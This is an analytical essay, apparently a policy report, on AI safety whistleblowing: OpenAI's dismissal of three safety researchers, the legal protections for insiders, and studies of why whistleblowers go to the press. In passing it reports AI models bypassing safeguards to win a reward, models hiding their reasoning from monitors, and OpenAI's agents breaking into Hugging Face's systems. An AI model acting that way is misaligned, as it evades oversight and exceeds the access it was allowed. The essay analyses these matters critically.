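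CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon mentioned a temporary ban on improving models, though ordinary readers could do little to bring one about. Benthall's objection is stronger against Coxon than against the Axios report, which describes two specific problems that researchers can test for. Developers reward models for passing tests, and a capable model may learn to win the reward by bypassing a safeguard. Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which no longer works well if the models hide it.

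Other critics found the warnings alarmist. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". A senior House Democrat anonymously told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary". Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in a product that might lead to their extinction (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Some people suspected that Anthropic was using fear as marketing before its stock market listing.

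Coxon was probably not motivated by marketing, since he gave up his Anthropic equity and also attacked OpenAI, where he still held equity. The fear was not new either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. These answers suggest the belief is sincere and fairly common, but they are not evidence that it is correct.

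At the New York hearing, Menin asked the companies to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know, and said it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's reasoning makes sense for someone deciding whether to train a model, but lawmakers who have to prioritize among many dangers need at least a rough estimate.

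The most serious objection is that nobody can check the warnings. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc notes. The Axios sources are even harder to assess because they included people outside the companies. Readers cannot tell how many had seen the tests and how many had heard about them from the same few colleagues.

Axios knows who its sources are and could compare their accounts, which counts in the report's favour. There is also some public evidence that unreleased models are powerful and hard to contain. An unreleased Anthropic model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills attributes the Hugging Face break-in to unreleased models. But only the companies' test records could show whether the newest models are as hard to control as the sources fear.

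An authority with the right powers can demand those records, whereas a reporter can only ask for them. The AI Office can demand them for models that a company offers in Europe, and state attorneys general demanded records from Meta after Frances Haugen's leak. An insider who wants someone to verify her warning therefore has a reason to contact an authority as well as a journalist. Some of the Axios sources may already have done so confidentially, without the public knowing.

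## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Eight weeks before the Axios report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The three say they were doing their jobs. The laws on protected reports barely mention outside safety organisations because they are neither newspapers nor authorities.

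Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies to keep their models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

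### OpenAI's account

An OpenAI spokesperson said on 1 October that the company had dismissed three people for violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI said an internal investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, and that safety teams' access to internal information requires deep trust. It did not name the three or say what they had shared.

After the dismissed researchers published a letter in response, OpenAI said in a second statement on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026). In its comments to Forlini, the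 company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not identify a document, a recipient or a particular rule in its statements.

### The researchers' account

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They gave further details on X. Forlini reports Korbak's and Wang's posts, and Koch and two co-authors quote Balesni in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

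| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and understood that senior leaders supported the work |
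| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting and later asked for the access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The three also deny leaking to the press. On 1 September, *The Information* published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues write that they were not the source and that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

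The letter objects to unclear rules, an abrupt dismissal and the effect on colleagues. Some coverage overstated it as a claim that OpenAI had fired the three for raising safety concerns. On X, Balesni went further than the letter and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

### What the two sides disagree about

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers or that Korbak's work involved talking to METR, but they disagree about how much he and Balesni were permitted to say. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", but the researchers write that the company was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time".

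Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have a clear general ban on sharing confidential material and still have no settled rule about what its contact person may tell an investigator it has invited in. OpenAI could help outsiders judge the dispute by publishing the rules that applied in August. It should be able to do this without revealing what anyone shared. Until then, the public has only an accusation without details and a denial from people who have an obvious interest in clearing their names.

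### Whether the law protects telling an evaluator

If OpenAI's suspicion is correct, one of the researchers told METR something confidential without permission. Even if he did so because he thought the information revealed a danger, SB 53 would not protect the disclosure, because METR is neither California's Attorney General nor a federal authority. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would not protect it either, because METR, though it was conducting an inquiry, is a nonprofit and not a public body.

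Both laws also protect reports to a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. A lawyer could argue that METR had this role in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had asked it to investigate. But METR's staff are not OpenAI's employees. The argument is also weaker the more independent an evaluator is, although independence is the reason for using one.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Senator Grassley's federal bill, would probably not change the answer. It doesn't list evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, though its wording on colleagues is slightly broader, because the insider needs only a reasonable belief that the person can investigate. The amendments proposed for outside testers would protect METR's staff if they reported a danger themselves, but would not extend protection to OpenAI's staff who report to METR.

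The three researchers would probably have counted as covered employees under SB 53, since their work dealt with models that escape control or hide their reasoning. The law would then have protected them if they took a qualifying concern to the Attorney General, but their main worry might not have qualified. Although serious, a gradual decline in how well people can monitor AI models is hard to present as a "specific and substantial" danger unless someone can say what a particular model is likely to do.

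A more basic difficulty with a whistleblower claim is that the researchers, by their own account, were doing assigned work and not reporting their employer. California employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. If OpenAI fired someone over an honest misunderstanding about what he could tell METR, the decision could be unfair but legal.

The researchers would have a better case if the facts were different. If Balesni had warned a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, for example, the law would have protected that internal report, and he could argue that the complaint about his outside contacts was a pretext. The letter describes no such report and mentions no legal claim. By early December, none of the three appeared to have announced a claim, although one in private arbitration might not be public.

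### The executive dismissed in January 2026

An earlier case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to prove that the stated reason for a firing is a pretext. In January 2026, the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. She had opposed AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI denied any link between her objections and the firing, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

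The timing is suspicious, but it is consistent with both accounts. An outsider would want to know whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to the launch, who decided to fire her, whether that person knew about her objection, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing. The company holds nearly all of this evidence, and it has good reasons not to publish a personnel complaint, even a genuine one.

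Managers might also act more eagerly on a real complaint about an employee because that person has been difficult about a launch. SB 53's burden of proof would favour the employee in such a case.

But she would first have to show that the law protected her objection. Erotica for adults is not a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would help her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law. If she just thought it was a bad idea, OpenAI could probably have fired her for saying so, and she might lose even if she proved that was the company's motive.

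The reason for an earlier dismissal, similar to the October ones, is also uncertain. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Riley recounts that Aschenbrenner later said the company had let him go after he shared a safety document with outside researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. That alliance is a third possible explanation, and public evidence doesn't rule out any of the three.

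### Why a company would insist on approved channels

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its safety staff tell outsiders, whatever happened in this case. A company that lets researchers decide what to share could lose a valuable training method and weaken its claim that the method is a trade secret.

Security is an even better argument. Anyone who learned of an unfixed software flaw, like the one OpenAI's agents exploited to reach Hugging Face, could use it against other companies. Test results can also reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards. A researcher who removes everything that looks sensitive may still leave in a detail that an attacker would recognise as useful, because nobody working on one project knows what outsiders have already learned from other projects.

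Balesni's work also raised a possible competition law problem, because rivals who agree not to build a certain kind of product can violate that law even if their purpose is safety. A company can reasonably want lawyers involved before its researchers discuss unreleased designs with people at other companies.

Leaks can also damage trust between colleagues. Safety researchers need to see unfinished models, embarrassing failures and frank internal arguments. If other teams expect them to pass such material on, those teams may write less down or stop inviting them to meetings, and the people most likely to notice a danger will see less. An executive also has a legitimate grievance if someone opens their private email, even by accident.

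These arguments justify having rules about outside contact, but they do not show that OpenAI's rules were clear or that the three broke them. They also assume that the approved channels will pass on bad news. Koch and his co-authors, who support whistleblowers, point out that OpenAI kept at least one incident involving its agents quiet for weeks, until external investigators found it. Altman admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

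The same article notes the awkward timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman said that giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. In late September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House's voluntary agreement, which committed companies to work with an independent evaluator. News of the dismissals broke two days later.

### The evaluators OpenAI approved in November

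Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff would work with OpenAI as "embedded assessors".

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project whose terms address many of OpenAI's worries about secrecy. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, will provide the devices they use on site, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies that received the researchers' letter, and Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

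OpenAI employees now have a clearer way to talk to an outsider. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors can talk with the relevant researchers and engineers. But Apollo, which he also quotes, says it cannot publish what it learns from those discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

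An engineer might tell Apollo's team that managers ignored a failed test. If Apollo finds the test in the records it can see, it can report the failure, subject to redactions. If the only evidence is a conversation between the engineer and her manager, OpenAI can keep her account out of the report. A journalist could publish her account after checking it with a second source. But Apollo can examine models and training data that no journalist will see, so it may be much better able to tell whether she is right.

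NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that the access it offers is not "employee-like". The programme also does not change employees' legal protection. OpenAI's permission makes a conversation with an assessor safer, but the company can narrow or withdraw that permission, and no whistleblower law clearly protects an employee who goes beyond it.

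### What other staff may conclude

The dismissals seem most likely to discourage open contact with outside experts. Korbak was METR's official contact, but by his account this did not protect him. A cautious colleague would now ask for written permission before each disclosure, or say nothing. Written permission would protect both the employee and the company's secrets, but it could slow an investigation that, the researchers argue, needed close communication to build trust.

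Wang's account could have a worse effect inside the company, because staff who believe she reported her own mistake within minutes and lost her job over it have a reason to hide similar mistakes. Hiding them would harm security, since a company can contain an error much faster when the person responsible admits it. If OpenAI has evidence of more serious misconduct, its silence about the details makes that belief harder to correct.

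Reporting to California's Attorney General looks safer by comparison, because a covered employee would at least have a legal claim if the company retaliated. But none of the three is known to have tried it, so their colleagues can't learn from the dismissals how well it works.

No one has publicly identified the source of the article in *The Information*, while three people who say they worked openly with outsiders have lost their jobs. Staff could conclude that an anonymous leak to the press is safer than an honest conversation with an evaluator, but also that a leak puts innocent colleagues under suspicion, as the three say happened to them.

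There is little direct evidence that the dismissals have deterred anyone. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers have become afraid to speak. They would know many of these people, but they give no numbers and have a stake in the answer. OpenAI says it encourages debate about safety and does not fire people for raising concerns. Staff surveys from before and after October would be more useful than either statement, but none appear to be public. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Far fewer signatures on a similar petition now would suggest fear, though people might also have changed their minds.

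The Axios report described the fears of OpenAI employees in late November, so the dismissals had not stopped information about those fears from reaching reporters. All its sources were anonymous, which would fit a shift from open discussion to secret contact with the press. But the sources included people from outside OpenAI, and some of them may have started talking to Axios before October.

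## What research on whistleblowers shows about the choice of channel

An AI insider might go to the press because she doesn't know the official channels, distrusts them, or finds that no law covers her concern. She might also be in a hurry, want the public to know, or want revenge. The remedy depends on the reason, since training could teach staff about the channels, but only legislators can extend the law to cover more concerns. Few researchers have studied AI staff directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies of government employees and corporate fraud.

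### What AI staff know about their options

In 2025 AIWI surveyed employees of frontier developers. It created a separate link for each company, spread the links through its network and collected no names. No respondent was confident that the government would act on a report. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described other early results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview:

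- 55 percent did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have.
- More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.

Some respondents thought that going straight to a journalist was their only option if they had an important concern. This is the most direct evidence that AI staff go to the press because they don't know they have other options, but Koch did not say how many people took part or how many gave that answer.

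People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey probably know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues do, so the survey may understate ignorance of it. Respondents may also distrust their employers more than average, which would make the survey overstate distrust.

Distrust can also keep employees from learning how official channels work. One respondent quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If so, an employee could not take the training without revealing her interest to the manager she might need to report.

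Awareness may have improved since then. Of the six companies AIWI rated, only OpenAI had published its policy. It expanded the policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. SB 53 now also requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights. Trust may be harder to build. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

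*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked on a frontier model, and a concern about accuracy may have nothing to do with danger. The answers are also about staying silent, not about choosing between a regulator and a reporter.

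AIWI has designed another survey with Coventry University. The survey includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to check that anonymous respondents work at frontier companies. No results appeared to be public by early December 2026.

### A tester who considered the press

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, faced this choice in late 2022, when he was an outside tester of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. He found its safety measures trivially easy to defeat, and his contacts at the company would not answer his questions.

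Labenz could not think of a regulator who would understand the problem. He considered the press but did not know which reporter to trust, and he worried that publicity would attract investment and speed up AI development. He asked friends who worked on AI safety, and one suggested OpenAI's board. After he spoke to a board member, OpenAI removed him from the programme on the grounds that he had talked to outsiders.

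Labenz thinks that without his friends he might have gone to the press, and that this would have been a mistake. Few testers have such friends, and Labenz lost his place because he consulted his.

### Federal employees who went to the media

Callahan and Dworkin tested several of the explanations statistically in *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why* (1994). Their main data came from a 1980 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The board sent questionnaires to 13,000 randomly selected staff at 15 agencies. Among those who had reported wrongdoing, 25 had gone to the media and 1,047 had not. Callahan and Dworkin also used a study by James Perry of Indiana University, who compared federal whistleblowers who had used formal channels with those who had gone outside them.

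Lack of knowledge about the official channels did little to explain why some whistleblowers went to the media. On three of five questions about those channels, this group knew less than other whistleblowers, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Fear of retaliation by senior officials explained more of the choice. In the media group, 96 percent had little or no confidence that officials above their supervisor would refrain from retaliating, compared with nearly 80 percent of other whistleblowers. The difference was statistically significant, but the media group was so small that it amounts to about four people. The two groups felt much the same about their immediate supervisors.

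Perry's data also suggest that the wrongdoer's rank matters. Reports to the media were more likely to implicate the people who dominated the organisation, and to concern frequent wrongdoing or sums above $100,000. However, Perry found his media whistleblowers by searching news stories and an activist's records. Big scandals are more likely to make the news, so this method may have exaggerated the difference.

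Callahan and Dworkin also expected people to turn to the media after an internal report had failed. Nearly 95 percent of media whistleblowers who had told someone in their work group said the problem remained at least partly unresolved, compared with 81 percent of the others. If the groups did not differ, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The survey also did not record the order of the reports, so some people may have called a reporter first.

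### Moving from internal to external reports

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one outside it.

According to AIWI, the SEC found in 2021 that three-quarters of the people who received its awards had first raised the matter internally. AIWI also studied six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies, including Frances Haugen and Daniel Kokotajlo, and reports that all six tried internal channels first.

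These samples overrepresent internal reports that failed, because an employee whose manager promptly fixes a problem has no reason to call the SEC and won't appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed the reports that such lists leave out, using nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to AIWI's summary of the study, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. A large number of reports may therefore mean that staff trust the system, not that the company is unusually corrupt. But well-run companies might both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the study does not prove that the reports prevented the fines.

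An AI employee cannot easily tell whether her own company's system works this well. None of the six AI companies in AIWI's ratings published how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them.

### What going outside achieves and costs

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It finds that employees, the media and industry regulators played important parts in detection, which did not depend on the usual watchdogs (investors, auditors and the SEC). The press can therefore expose wrongdoing that official watchdogs miss, although undetected frauds cannot be counted.

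Reporting outside the company seems to be both more effective and more dangerous than reporting internally. In a comparison of 33 people wrongfully fired for whistleblowing, those who reported externally tended to bring about more change but suffered more extensive retaliation. They also had better evidence, which may explain their success as much as their choice of channel does. Since all 33 lost their jobs, the comparison can't show which channel is more likely to get someone fired.

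In the sample that Beri and Baker studied, 57 to 67 percent of whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. The figures are ranges because the records were incomplete.

The six people AIWI followed had similarly mixed outcomes. Three founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. AIWI also reports that every case led to some change at the company, but this is limited evidence that warnings work, because AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and warnings that change nothing seldom become well known.

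AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* also counts 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety that reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all of AIWI's named cases from nearly a decade. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common. That may be true, but a count of selected cases cannot establish a trend, and this one leaves out confidential reports to regulators.

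Some of these leaks prompted officials to act. In August 2025 the press revealed an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

AIWI's collection also includes a February 2026 case of a company looking for leakers. OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read employees' Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news stories with internal messages and work out who had access to the leaked information.

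### How often the SEC rewards a tip

The SEC's whistleblower programme is the best available example of a mature official channel. Beri and Baker credit it with recovering more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In fiscal 2024 it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips.

These figures show how much competition there is for the staff's attention, but their ratio is not the chance that a good tip will succeed. Many tips are useless, most awards reward information from earlier years, and a tip can help investigators without earning an award. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, which would mean roughly 500 to 800 tips per employee each year.

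Debevoise reports that the SEC's payments to whistleblowers have since fallen steeply, to $60 million in fiscal 2025, which may partly reflect closer scrutiny of claims. Neither the number of tips nor the money paid shows how long people waited for an award or how soon officials first acted on a tip.

The reward gives people a reason to avoid the press, at least at first. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto warn that whistleblowers who contact the media first often risk losing the reward. Koch explains that this is because the SEC may no longer treat their information as new. Money therefore seems a poor explanation for leaks to the press.

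### Which explanations the evidence supports

Distrust is the best-supported explanation for going to journalists. It appears in the survey of AI staff and among the federal employees who went to the media. In 40 to 83 percent of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on a report but reported anyway. Distrust may lead far more people to stay silent than to contact a newspaper.

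Ignorance of official reporting channels is clearly common at AI companies, but it is harder to show that it causes leaks. AIWI did not compare people who had gone to the press with people who had gone to a regulator. If both groups know equally little about the official channels, ignorance can't explain why they chose differently. It could still make the press the default, because everyone knows about newspapers but few engineers could name the right state office.

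None of these studies measured the effect of gaps in the law, but Kokotajlo's experience suggests that such gaps matter. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* quotes him as wanting an option to "keep your job and quietly talk to relevant regulators". SB 53 has offered some of his successors that option since January 2026. If gaps in the law were the main reason for leaks, staff who work on catastrophic risks should now leak less often. The California Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, may provide a rough test.

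There is less evidence that urgency affects the choice of channel. At least two-thirds of the people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which typically went on for about three years. A regulator that took six months could still have helped in many of those cases. AI incidents can develop much faster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems about six weeks after an internal team noticed their behaviour. Urgency may therefore matter more to AI insiders than it did to earlier whistleblowers.

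The wish to inform the public is difficult to separate from other moral motives. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases, but someone with a moral motive might choose a regulator as readily as a reporter. The wish to inform the public best explains the choices of people like Jacob Coxon, who wanted to change public opinion and had no particular violation to report. His decision to post on X also fits a study described in ExposeFacts' *Whistleblowers losing faith in media impact*, in which whistleblowers said the news media no longer reached enough people, and some of them might choose another medium next time.

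Some whistleblowers have personal motives, but these are probably not the main reason people choose the press. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases and a desire for social status in only one. Callahan and Dworkin found no support in earlier research for the idea that people who go to the media have different motives from other whistleblowers. A grudge can also develop because managers ignored a warning or punished the person who gave it. None of these researchers measured factional disputes, which could matter more at AI companies, where staff disagree about how fast to build the technology.

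An insider's motive is also weak evidence of whether she is right, because a test result handed over by a resentful employee can be authentic, and employees can misread results even when they are sincere.

### How far findings about fraud apply to AI

Findings about people's motives probably apply to the AI industry better than findings about results. Fear of senior managers and frustration after an ignored warning do not depend on the industry. AI insiders may feel both more strongly, because the chief executive often makes the decisions that worry them, such as when to release a model. Beri and Baker add that the industry is small and tight-knit, which raises the social risk of speaking out.

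Success rates in fraud cases are a poor guide to what an AI insider can expect. Fraud is illegal, and investigators can often prove it from accounts and emails. An AI danger may break no law, and experts may disagree about whether it exists. An accountant who finds a forged invoice can usually tell that something is wrong, but an AI insider may struggle to judge a risk. Koch recalled that a senior member of one company's safety staff called the difficulty of judging risks an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower.

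The federal survey is also 46 years old. Its respondents had no anonymous web forms or encrypted messages, and their employers could not use an AI model to search everyone's email for the source of a leak.

Better evidence would have to come from AI companies themselves, but there are few people to survey. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems, and he expects that perhaps dozens will ever raise one publicly. Because very few staff will have had to choose a channel, even an excellent survey would mostly record what they think they would do.
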